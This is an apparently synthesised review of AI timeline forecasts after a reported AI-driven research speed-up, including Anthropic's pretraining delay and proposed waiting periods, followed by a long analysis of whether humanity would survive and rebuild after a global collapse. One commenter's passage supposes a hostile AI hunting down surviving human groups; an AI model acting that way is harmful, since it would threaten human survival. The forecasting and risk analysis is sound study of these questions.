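*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's figures that AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, the speed-up due to AI is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's main estimate to 1 gives 1.72. But if the true acceleration is 1.4 times, the figure for all developers, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.3.

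A 1.7-fold speed-up puts Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. This surprised the forecasters, whose latest forecasts were less than three months old. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 was below 4%.

That model simulates how automation feeds back into research. It passes through several milestones:

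- an automated coder, which replaces a company's programmers;
- a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI;
- "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate nearly all white-collar work;
- superintelligence.

Between the first two, AI must acquire "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. In August, Lifland and colleagues also changed the model so that software improvements take effect only after a training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

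In November all of the update's authors forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. The authors used several simple methods alongside the full model:

| Method | Date for SAR |
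|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

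The two dates for research taste differ because only one takes into account uncertainty in the calculation's parameters. Of the two dates for index points, one applies if the staff's reports of past speed-ups are accurate, and the other applies if almost all of the speed-up happened in the past year.

The dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most of the methods rely on figures from Anthropic or on METR's analysis of them. The date from Davidson's model assumes that a software explosion happens, and Davidson thinks the evidence on that "could go either way". The straight-line extrapolation and the method based on Anthropic's automation figures could give dates that are too late, because they ignore any further speed-up from automation.

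The February date comes from the fewer than 4% of simulations in Kokotajlo's version that reached a 1.7-fold speed-up in time. If the model failed because its structure is wrong, these simulations are no more trustworthy than the others. The date also moves later when the authors keep only simulations that had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because the speed-up grows more slowly in those. They looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

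A surprising measurement may also be wrong. Suppose someone gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7, and thought METR had an 80% chance of reporting one if it was real and a 10% chance of reporting one if it was not. After reading the report, they should think there is a 25% chance that the speed-up is real. If the chance of a false report was only 2%, they should think there is a 63% chance. How much the report should change a forecast therefore depends heavily on how much the forecaster trusts METR's analysis, whose main evidence is secret.

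### Other explanations for the acceleration

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by the forum author nostalgebraist, responds to METR's report with a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from this kind of training a year later. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, one might expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company sped up only once.

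Earlier work by Epoch AI is consistent with this, as is METR's lower figure for all developers. On three of Epoch's four measures of ability, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, while the fourth showed no acceleration. However, METR saw internal evidence about causes that nostalgebraist did not see, and it already allowed for other factors in late 2025. Its claim that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration may well be right, but the published data do not establish it.

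The benchmark scores also fit a different pattern. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, its speed-up would be about 1.5 times.

Readers had also criticised the AI Futures Project's model before METR's report. One objected to its assumption that time horizons grow faster than exponentially and eventually become infinite, pointing out that chess programs far surpassed people without becoming able to solve infinitely long puzzles. A fellow commenter suggested that an infinite horizon only means AI can do things people could never do in any amount of time. The group pointed out that users can switch the assumption off. Another reader lost some trust in the group when its headline date moved from 2027 to 2031. Less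 than a year later, the new evidence brought most of its forecasts back to 2027.

Davidson separates two questions that are easy to run together: when AI will automate AI research, and whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards. METR's report persuaded Davidson that automation was much closer, but moved him only moderately towards expecting an explosion. Davidson divides the loop into three stages:

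- How much research labour does more capable AI supply? This stage looks much stronger than Davidson had thought, because moderate gains in ability recently led to large gains in labour.
- How much does extra labour add to total research effort? This looks somewhat stronger, although computing power could still become a bottleneck.
- How much does extra effort improve AI? This looks slightly stronger, because some recent progress, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, came more easily than expected.

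Someone who accepts nostalgebraist's explanation should put less weight on the first stage and more on the third. Progress did speed up, so if extra AI labour was not the reason, the research must have been more productive than people expected. This higher productivity could make a later explosion more likely even though the loop has hardly started, but it could also be a one-time gain from a new training method.

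### Slowing down on purpose

The forecasts of SAR in 2027 apply only if nobody slows development substantially. If someone gives a 70% chance of SAR in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay SAR past that year, the overall chance is 56%.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading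 US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, models the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can use whatever it discovers when training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could slow progress more than the delay does.

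A waiting period would have a larger effect because it acts directly on the feedback loop. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones, and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea separately with the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The table gives Lifland's median delays and Gould and Bostock's delays to superintelligence.

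| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to AI that beats top experts | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Superintelligence is delayed by more than the length of a single wait, because the company has to wait again for each new model. The delay is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, so a rule with exceptions would probably cause less delay. All of these estimates come from a forecasting model that failed to predict the recent acceleration.

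Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these proposals would not provide that time. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making AI safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. He wants a pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. A delay at one company may also do little to postpone a takeoff if its competitors continue at full speed.

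## Whether humanity would survive a collapse

Recovery after a collapse depends first on whether the survivors die out within a few generations. Wiblin and Harris (2021) write in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* that Rodriguez may have spent more time on this question than anyone else.

### Three disasters

Rodriguez estimates how likely each of three increasingly severe disasters would be to lead to extinction within about a generation. She expresses each estimate in words that stand for a range of probabilities.

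| Disaster | Survivors at first | How long supplies would last | Survivors after the early shortages and shocks | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 50% and leaves infrastructure and climate intact | 4 billion | Several months to a year for billions of people, and up to a decade or more for far fewer | 10–100 million | "Exceedingly unlikely", presumably under 1% |
| A nuclear war kills 90%, destroys infrastructure and cools the climate | 800 million | About a year to more than a decade | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | "Very unlikely", 1–10% |
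| A nuclear and biological war kills 99.99%, with similar damage | 800,000 | More than a decade, until the supplies spoil | Tens of thousands | "Fairly unlikely", about 11–30% |

The 1–10% range comes from a reader's comment on the study. Rodriguez thinks the third disaster is 10 to 20 percentage points more dangerous than the second, so the last range adds those points.

In the first case, Rodriguez doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. If it did, 4 billion people would have to live on the food already in shops, warehouses and grain stores. Rodriguez calls the time they could do so the "grace period", a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, she said the food would last only days or weeks, but the study's estimate of months seems more likely. One reader estimated that the world has about six months of food stored at the end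 of the year, and about three just before the Northern Hemisphere harvest.

Rodriguez expects survivors to compete violently for the remaining supplies until few enough people are left to live on them. Those people would then use what remained while they learned to farm, fish and hunt. Sociologists find that people mostly cooperate after hurricanes and earthquakes, but those people can usually expect outside help.

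Many people already know how to grow their own food, since between 1 and 2 billion live in subsistence farming households. If half of them died and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming, at least 50 million farmers would remain. Other survivors might find it harder to feed themselves. Members of the Burke and Wills expedition died in the Australian desert partly because they did not know how to prepare a local plant safely, though local people lived well there. Rodriguez checked a best-selling survival handbook and found almost all the knowledge that several such expeditions had lacked. Reading about a skill is much easier than using it while hungry, but humanity would survive even if most groups failed.

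One commenter thought this case was too pessimistic, because half as many people would need half as much food and could farm the best half of the land. The commenter added that the world's cattle, sheep, pigs and goats could provide hundreds of billions of person-days of food, and each 100 billion would feed 4 billion people for 25 days. Another commenter thought that fear of infection could keep people away from essential jobs, and that starving people might hunt edible animals to extinction.

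In the second case, Rodriguez assumes that the war destroys 55% of supplies. Only a fifth as many people would survive as in the first case, so each would still have 2.25 times as much. The cold would last one to ten years, and farming would probably remain possible in places such as Australia and New Zealand. Fallout would also be uneven. Rodriguez estimates that a war with today's US and Russian arsenals could make up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land deadly. Abandoned nuclear reactors might melt down too, but Australia has only one, and the Chernobyl accident contaminated an area equal to about 2% of Australia.

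A reader objected that even a 1% chance of extinction after a collapse was too high, because 800 million people lived on Earth in about 1750 and yields of some major crops have since risen more than sixfold. This is a good reason to expect many survivors, but farmers would lose much of that gain in yields without fertiliser and machinery.

In the third case, food would spoil long before 800,000 people could eat it all. The greater danger is that the survivors would be too scattered to form lasting communities. Rodriguez calculates that if they were spread evenly in groups of ten, each group would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another, and groups of 100 would have to search an area the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Survivors could find each other by lighting fires on high ground, repairing radios or meeting in abandoned cities while looking for supplies.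 They might also drive, though estimates of how long stored petrol stays usable range from a few months to five years.

Rodriguez guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Even a disaster that left 80,000 survivors would have killed 99.999% of humanity.

80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* gives a more optimistic version of her view, with a 90% to 97% chance of eventual recovery after a nuclear disaster that kills 90% to 99.99% of people. That leaves at most a 10% chance of extinction and permanent stagnation combined, which conflicts with a worst-case extinction risk of 11% to 30%.

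### Why many separate groups make extinction unlikely

A drought in Chile would not hurt survivors in Tasmania. If there are *n* groups, and each has an independent chance *q* of dying out, the chance that they all die out is

*P* = *q*ⁿ

The table applies this to 800,000 survivors, using group sizes and failure rates that Rodriguez considers.

| Groups | Chance that each group dies out | Chance that all of them die out |
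|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,100 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 4,600 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Rodriguez thinks 90% is the highest reasonable failure rate for a group of 10,000, and 80% for a group of 100,000. People might be safer in larger groups, but there would be fewer groups, and so fewer chances for at least one to succeed.

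The result depends on the groups failing independently. Suppose there is also a chance *s* of a threat that kills every group. The formula becomes

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*ⁿ

With 80 groups, a *q* of 90% and an *s* of 5%, the chance of extinction rises from 1 in 4,600 to about 1 in 20. Adding more groups cannot bring it below 5%.

A shared threat can greatly raise the chance of extinction even if it doesn't kill everyone by itself. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the cold is much worse than expected, in which case each of the 80 groups has a 99.9% chance of dying out. Otherwise, each has an 88.9% chance. Each group's overall chance of dying out is still 90%, but the chance that they all die out is now about 9%, over 400 times as high as if the groups' fates were independent.

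Rodriguez accepts that her calculations understate the risk if the groups' fates are linked. A nuclear winter would affect everyone to some degree, and survivors everywhere might be too traumatised or distrustful to cooperate. They might also end up in one habitable region, where a single drought or war could affect them all.

Another problem, which one commenter noticed, is that the calculation for the first case starts with all 4 billion people, even though Rodriguez expects conflict to reduce them to between 10 and 100 million. Rodriguez calls a 99% failure rate for very large groups implausible, but if 50 million people remained, each of the original 4 billion would have had a 98.75% chance of dying. It would be better to start with the people left after the conflict. This probably wouldn't change the conclusion much, since 10 million is still more than twelve times the number of survivors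 in the third case.

### The smallest population that could persist

In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez suggested that about 300 people could be enough to rebuild the species. The figure comes from a study of Ashkenazi Jews. According to the study, about 10 million people today descend from some 350 who lived 600 to 800 years ago. The descendants have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but the population still grew quickly. This is good evidence that a few hundred founders can provide enough genetic variety, but weaker evidence that 300 people could survive alone, because the founders lived among much larger populations with farms, towns and trade.

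*Spatio‐Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size in an Expanding Metapopulation* (2025), a paper on otters, describes a similar rule of thumb from conservation biology. A population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid harmful inbreeding in the short term, and at least 500 to keep its ability to adapt in the long term. Some biologists would double both numbers. Effective size measures how quickly a population loses genetic variety, and is usually smaller than the number of individuals, partly because some have no offspring. If it were a third of the total, an effective size of 50 would require 150 people, and 500 would require 1,500.

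Simulations also suggest that inbreeding threatens only very small groups. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* (2019) modelled Neanderthal populations that started with between 50 and 5,000 members. When inbreeding was as harmful as it is in modern humans, only the populations of 50 were at risk of extinction. But the researchers ran each simulation only ten times. A population with a 10% chance of dying out would survive all ten runs about a third of the time, so the simulations could easily have missed moderate risks.

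Inbreeding may not be the main danger. A population biologist, commenting on Convergence Analysis's list of crucial questions, imagined 10,000 survivors in about 100 scattered groups of 100. These groups would be more likely to die out from bad weather, a shortage of tools, lost practical knowledge or bad luck than from inbreeding. Together they would still have plenty of genetic variety, and a little migration would be enough to spread it between them.

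Luck matters more in a very small group. If a band has four children, the chance that all are the same sex is 1 in 8. With 20 children, it is about 1 in 500,000. *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of luck by following the descendants of a single woman. A large population stays steady if women have about 2.1 children each on average, but a lineage in the model needed an average of about 2.7 to have any chance of lasting indefinitely. Of 100 simulated lineages with an average of 2.1, only six survived.

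The 2.7 figure assumes that every child lives to adulthood. If half died before then, women would need about 5.4 children each. The model follows one woman's descendants, with no partners from outside, so it exaggerates the danger for a group of several hundred. But it also leaves out droughts and epidemics, which would make survival harder.

*Living on the edge*, another study of Neanderthals, uses a much higher minimum. Its model counts any population below 5,000 as extinct, assuming that so few could not recover. Because this is an assumption, it does not show that 300 is too few. The lower figure is plausible as a genetic minimum, but 300 people would need to multiply quickly or join other groups before bad luck wiped them out.

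### Refuges and emergency food

Some places would be much safer than others. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on how different regions would cope with nuclear war, asteroid impacts, large eruptions, pandemics and the loss of electricity and other infrastructure. They found no region resilient to all of these. Australia did best overall because it is remote, grows a large surplus of food and has several climate zones. But its alliance with the United States could make it a target, and it would still need trade.

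New Zealand and Iceland also have good prospects if something blocks the sunlight, since they can feed themselves and the surrounding ocean would limit the cooling. However, both have volcanoes, and New Zealand has little industry. Jehn and colleagues based their comparison partly on how often the literature mentioned each country and partly on their own judgement, so they do not offer it as a definitive ranking.

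Humanity might survive a collapse in places that could not maintain modern industry. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands produce far more food than they need, and people there could continue to farm. But these countries could not run an industrial society without imports, which would be a serious problem for rebuilding.

Rodriguez expects fishing to help survivors through a nuclear winter. Jehn and colleagues report that catches would probably fall in most places, though some tropical waters might do better. Seaweed looks more promising, especially around the Pacific. Frost could damage most drinking water systems north of 25°N.

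People could also make food without sunlight. Some bacteria grow on methane, the main component of natural gas, and factories can turn them into protein. *Methane Single Cell Protein* (2022) estimates that production could meet the world's protein needs within 2.5 to 4.5 years, at a retail price of $3 to $5 per kilogram. That would be too late for many people if stocks ran out after a year. But 1% of that output would supply protein for about 80 million people, far more than humanity needs to avoid extinction.

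These factories need gas, machinery and skilled workers, so they are more likely to prevent a collapse than to help people after one. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, which estimates crop losses after a worldwide failure of infrastructure, suggests simpler options, such as growing seaweed or extracting protein from leaves. Its estimates assume that people could make and distribute enough hand tools and equipment for working animals. Without them, harvests would be smaller.

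Many of these studies are about feeding billions of people, which is much harder than keeping a few thousand alive. Emergency food could therefore save a huge number of lives while only slightly lowering the risk of extinction.

### How far to trust the estimates

Rodriguez worked half-time for about a year on collapse and recovery, but reports spending only 5 to 10 hours on whether people could survive without modern food, water and power, and 1 to 2 hours on conflict after a pandemic. The parts specific to the third case took about three hours, and some of their sources were "random unvetted websites". Rodriguez calls the study a first step.

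She looked for a convincing story of how the survivors might all die and did not find one. This should lower anyone's estimate of the risk, but a short search could easily miss something. As ÓhÉigeartaigh points out, human extinction would require events that have been very rare or unprecedented, so a story may sound implausible only because nothing like it has happened before.

The historical evidence has a similar weakness, because no past collapse shows what happens when every region is in trouble at once. When the Western Roman Empire fell, the Eastern Empire survived and civilisations elsewhere flourished. In Hiroshima, trains were running again about two days after the atomic bomb, but the rest of Japan could send help.

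Rodriguez accepts that the modern world is more connected, but argues that a collapse would cut many of those connections. Once people lived in isolated farming communities, one community's failure would no longer bring down the others. This seems right for the later years, but it is less reassuring about the first months, when a disease could still spread by air and people everywhere would be running out of the same imported goods.

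### Threats that could reach every group

The case for survival is weakest against a threat that people can't avoid by moving. Rodriguez expects a pathogen that spreads only between people to die out as groups become isolated. A pathogen that lived in wild animals or soil might not, and the mirror bacteria described earlier could be especially hard to escape. Fear of infection could also keep small groups apart for so long that they never became large enough to last.

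Leftover weapons are another danger. Rodriguez doubts that people who can barely feed themselves could launch a nuclear or biological attack on survivors around the world. One commenter replied that survivors might regain the ability to use such weapons before they rebuilt governments able to restrain them. A partial collapse could be more dangerous in this respect than a complete one, because some groups would still have working weapons.

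Another commenter thought most of the extinction risk from war would come from future wars with far larger arsenals, including millions of nuclear weapons, many different pathogens and billions of drones that hunted survivors, even in bunkers. A hostile AI could also hunt down the remaining groups. In both cases, the groups would no longer face independent risks, so being scattered across the world would protect them much less. Rodriguez's percentages do not cover disasters like these, which belong in *d*, the chance that a disaster kills everyone directly.

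## Whether survivors would rebuild an industrial civilisation

Even if some groups survived a collapse, their descendants might remain foragers or farmers until a natural disaster killed them. Rodriguez examined this possibility in her companion draft on technological stagnation, which she wrote between October 2019 and April 2020. She published it unfinished more than two years later, with a warning that parts of it were probably badly wrong. In the draft, survivors start as hunter-gatherers, so they would have to return to farming before they could industrialise.

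### Farming

People in several parts of the world invented farming separately within about 5,000 years of one another, after modern humans had lived without it for nearly 300,000 years. The leading explanation is that the climate became warmer and steadier after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago, which made it practical to depend on crops. Rodriguez concludes that farming would probably return within years wherever the climate allowed it.

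The separate origins of farming are good evidence that it doesn't need rare luck once conditions are right. They are much weaker evidence about other climates, because every case comes from the same period of unusually stable climate. If the climate after a collapse were very different, people might go on foraging for as long as their ancestors did.

In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Florian Jehn estimates that survivors would take about 2,000 years to re-establish agriculture, or perhaps 500 if they had not lost everything. People in the Near East took around 2,000 years to get from their first attempts at farming to established agriculture, but they had to start with wild plants. Survivors could sow existing crops, including seed from the vaults that many countries keep. Rodriguez's estimate therefore seems more realistic for the first few generations, and Jehn's for people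 who had lost both the crops and the skills.

Industry also needs farms that can feed many people who don't farm. Rodriguez thinks survivors could approach the productivity of British farms after the agricultural revolution, when one farm worker could support five other people. They would have to rotate crops, spread manure and wood ash, crush bones for phosphorus and forge ploughs, none of which requires modern industry.

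Survivors could still get stuck at subsistence farming. People who grow barely enough to eat can't risk part of a harvest on an untested method, so harvests and the population stay small, and fewer people produce fewer new ideas. Rodriguez thinks traps like this probably slowed humanity down the first time. Survivors would have an advantage, because they could copy methods from books and old tools instead of risking food on new ones.

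### Why industry arose only once

The industrial revolution began in one place, eighteenth-century Britain, and historians disagree about why. Some think a growing population with money to spend on goods was enough. On this view, the Roman Empire and Song dynasty China could each have industrialised with better luck. Song China's registered households nearly tripled between 980 and 1101, and its inventors developed movable-type printing, the blast furnace and water-powered textile machinery. Growth stalled in the thirteenth century as the dynasty fell.

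Other historians think industrialisation required abundant natural resources, and so was possible only for a society that could extract them on a large scale, such as a colonial empire.

A third group thinks Britain also needed an unusual set of institutions and habits. Coal was cheap and wages were high, which made it worth inventing machines to replace workers. Britain had educated people who could design the machines and a culture that encouraged them to try. Some trace the high wages to the Black Death, which left fewer workers and more wealth for each survivor. But Rodriguez cites research by Gregory Clark which found that these gains disappeared within a century. Other European countries suffered the same plague and did not industrialise first. Carl Frey thinks Britain was first because its government sided with the owners of machines, while the French government sided with the workers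 who stood to lose their jobs.

If large markets are enough to produce industry, it should return fairly soon after the population recovers. If resources were decisive, its return depends on what remains in the ground. If Britain's institutions were a rare accident, industry could take a very long time to return.

The Industrial Revolution cannot settle whether such revolutions are likely or extremely rare, because there would be only one to study in either case. British machines and methods spread through trade before any other region could industrialise independently. The Americas come closest to a second test. People there had farmed for thousands of years but were nowhere near industrial technology in 1500. The *End Notes* to William MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future* accept that nobody knows when, or whether, they would have industrialised without European conquest.

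We can infer little from one case about how long industry usually takes to follow farming. Suppose industry has the same chance of starting in any year after farming begins, and it happened to start after 10,000 years. The 90% confidence interval for the average wait would then run from about 3,300 to 195,000 years.

### Rodriguez's calculation

Rodriguez's central estimate of the average wait between farming and industry is 10,000 years, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years. Her pessimistic estimate assumes that Britain industrialised unusually early, and that industry would arrive that soon in only 10% of cases if history were rerun many times. The average wait is then about 90,000 years, with a range of 4,400 to 280,000 years.

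These figures describe people starting from nothing. Survivors would inherit much from the earlier civilisation, so Rodriguez guesses how much each difference in their circumstances would speed up or slow down rebuilding.

| Difference from the first time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover tools and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
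| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| **All five multiplied together** | **2.7 to 90 times** |

She rounds the result to 3–90 times. Dividing 10,000 years by 90 and by 2.7 gives about 100 to 3,700 years. Dividing 90,000 years by the same numbers gives 1,000 to 33,000 years.

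The last step compares the wait with the chance that nature kills everyone first. If recovery takes *T* years on average and natural extinction takes *N* years on average, and each has a constant yearly chance, then

chance of recovery = *N* / (*N* + *T*)

For *N*, Rodriguez uses two of the survival-record bounds described earlier: 870,000 years for the genus *Homo*, and an extremely cautious 14,000 years for *Homo sapiens*. The table gives the formula's results for her recovery times.

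| Average time to recover | If natural extinction has a 1 in 14,000 chance each year | If it has a 1 in 870,000 chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99% | 99.99% |
| 3,700 years | 79% | 99.6% |
| 10,000 years (no help from what survives) | 58% | 99% |
| 33,000 years | 30% | 96% |
| 300,000 years (as long as the whole of human history) | 4.5% | 74% |

Rodriguez's headline range is 97% to 99.99%. The lower figure is 97% rather than 96%, apparently because she divided 90,000 years by 3 at this stage instead of by 2.7.

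The result depends little on how lucky Britain was. Even if the average wait for industry were 195,000 years, and survivors were only 2.7 times as fast as the first farmers, the chance of recovery would still be about 92%. The result depends more on the estimate for institutions, which accounts for most of the speed-up and which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, survivors would be between 0.5 and 9 times as fast, the longest recovery time would rise from 33,000 to 165,000 years, and the chance of recovery would fall to 84%.

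A bigger problem is that the formula treats recovery as certain if people survive long enough. If there were a 10% chance that something made industry permanently impossible, the chance of recovery could not exceed 90%, no matter how long people survived or how quickly they would otherwise rebuild.

Rodriguez now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely than the draft suggests, though she does not give a new number. Her main reason is that extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers and last for hundreds of thousands of years.

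### Estimates from the pace of history

Jehn estimates the time to recover by adding together three typical transitions from the past.

| Transition | Typical time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging to early farming | 2,000 years | Early agriculture in the Near East |
| Early farming to a complex pre-industrial state | 2,500 years | The growth of social complexity in 23 regional histories |
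| Pre-industrial to industrial society | 500 years | The falling share of workers in farming since about 1500 |
| **Total** | **About 5,000 years (3,400 to 8,500)** | |

The middle figure has the best evidence. Wand and Hoyer used records from Seshat, a large historical database, and found that complexity in each region tended to follow an S-shaped curve, with most of the growth taking around 2,500 years. States also arose independently in China, Europe and the Americas, so this step seems fairly repeatable.

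The last figure, 500 years, is much weaker because it covers only how long industrialisation took in places where it happened, not any wait for it to begin. Rodriguez's 10,000 years includes that wait, which explains why Jehn's estimate for going from farming to industry is only 3,000 years, even though it doesn't account for surviving tools and books.

A society that could learn from the past might industrialise much faster than either estimate. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, using technology that other countries had already developed. Jehn expects survivors to take the full 500 years, since they would have no industrial countries to learn from or trade with. But they would have machines to take apart and manuals to read, so their pace would fall somewhere between that of modern China and that of eighteenth-century Britain.

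One commenter on Rodriguez's draft was far more optimistic, and expected survivors to have technology from well into the twentieth century within ten years of most collapses. The commenter reasoned that people would still know about germs and basic physics, and that plenty of generators would be left. This might be right about what survivors could use, but making replacements is much harder, because even a simple generator requires copper wire, bearings and accurate machine tools.

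With an average recovery time of 5,000 years and the lower extinction rate, Rodriguez's formula gives a 99.4% chance of recovery. Jehn doesn't conclude that recovery is that likely. The 5,000 years is the sum of three stages, each under good conditions, and no single society has gone through all three that way. Jehn thinks survivors would probably return to pre-industrial levels within a few thousand years if the environment were still in reasonable shape, but considers anything beyond that quite uncertain.

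### What past collapses suggest

Early societies often recovered from large population losses. Riris and colleagues (2024), whose work Jehn describes, combined radiocarbon dates from 16 studies covering the past 30,000 years. More people leave more material to date, so the number of dated finds gives a rough measure of population. Populations fell repeatedly in every region they studied. Most of these declines lasted 100 to 500 years, and the longest lasted about 2,000.

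Societies that had suffered more declines tended to recover faster from the next one. Jehn suggests that modern civilisation could recover more slowly because it has little experience of recovering from decline. This is possible, but the pattern comes from small prehistoric societies that produced their own food, and it may not apply to people who have always bought theirs.

A city or region can also take far longer to recover than civilisation as a whole. Rome had about a million inhabitants in the first two centuries AD and did not pass that number again until the 1930s. Long before then, people elsewhere had built larger cities and invented railways and electric power. Recovery from a worldwide collapse would depend on whether at least one region industrialised, since its methods could then spread to the others, as Britain's did.

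Political collapse could interrupt progress towards industrialisation, as it may have done in Song China. Luke Kemp argues in *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of studies of past and present societies, that inequality and extractive hierarchy make societies fragile. If survivors rebuilt unequal, extractive states, these might keep collapsing before any of them industrialised, and surviving machines and books would do little to prevent this.

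### Fuel

Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools, and people have since burned much of the easiest coal and oil. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* explains how to rebuild technology from scratch, told 80,000 Hours that survivors would struggle to get much oil but would still have plenty of coal. They could dig it from open pits, particularly in China and Russia.

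The *What We Owe The Future* notes support this with figures. In 2010, the coal remaining near the surface contained about 7,800 exajoules of energy, compared with the about 7,400 exajoules the world used from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. One American mine, North Antelope Rochelle, contains about 24 exajoules, more than half of what the world used from fossil fuels between 1800 and 1850.

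Rodriguez adds that this mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's total output in 1850. Survivors could not match that pace without the mine's enormous machines, but they would not need to. Distance may be the harder problem, because coal in Wyoming would be of little use to people in New Zealand until they could ship it across the Pacific.

Survivors without coal would have to find another source of intense heat. *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, an extract from a 2015 essay by Dartnell, argues that modern industry has few good ways to produce such heat except by burning something. Mirrors can focus sunlight to boil water and drive a generator, but they cannot easily reach the temperature of a blast furnace. Solar panels would come much later, because they require silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips, and a society would already need plenty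 of energy to purify it.

Charcoal is the most promising substitute for coal. It burns hotter, and Brazil uses it to make a large share of its steel. After a disaster that killed most people, forests would grow back over abandoned farms within a decade or two, so wood would be plentiful at first. As the population grew, farms and forests would compete for land again. Wood was becoming expensive in Elizabethan England for this reason, which is partly why people turned to coal. Survivors with no coal might therefore start to industrialise and then stall.

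Wind and water could provide some of the remaining energy. Rodriguez describes a traditional windmill that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. The average European lifestyle requires about 40,000 a year, and the American one about 90,000. One windmill could therefore supply roughly one European, although a society rebuilding its first workshops would need far less energy per person.

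Some countries have industrialised without relying much on coal. Argentina and Brazil depended mainly on hydropower, oil and gas in the early stages, and the Philippines depended on oil. However, these countries could buy turbines and drilling equipment from countries that had already industrialised. Survivors would have no such suppliers and probably little oil.

In a 2022 post reproduced on the website upcarta, MacAskill summarised Dartnell's essay as concluding that it would be difficult to industrialise again without fossil fuels. This is consistent with what Dartnell said in the interview. The essay imagines a world without accessible coal. Another century or two of mining could bring that about, but enough coal remains today for at least one recovery.

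### Metals and minerals

Metals are less of a problem, because using them doesn't destroy them. Miners have taken much of the richest ore, but cities and landfills contain huge quantities of refined metal. Survivors could start by melting this scrap, without having to find and refine ore first as early smiths did. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that survivors could smelt the frame of a ruined skyscraper even after 1,000 years, since badly rusted steel is in effect a very rich ore.

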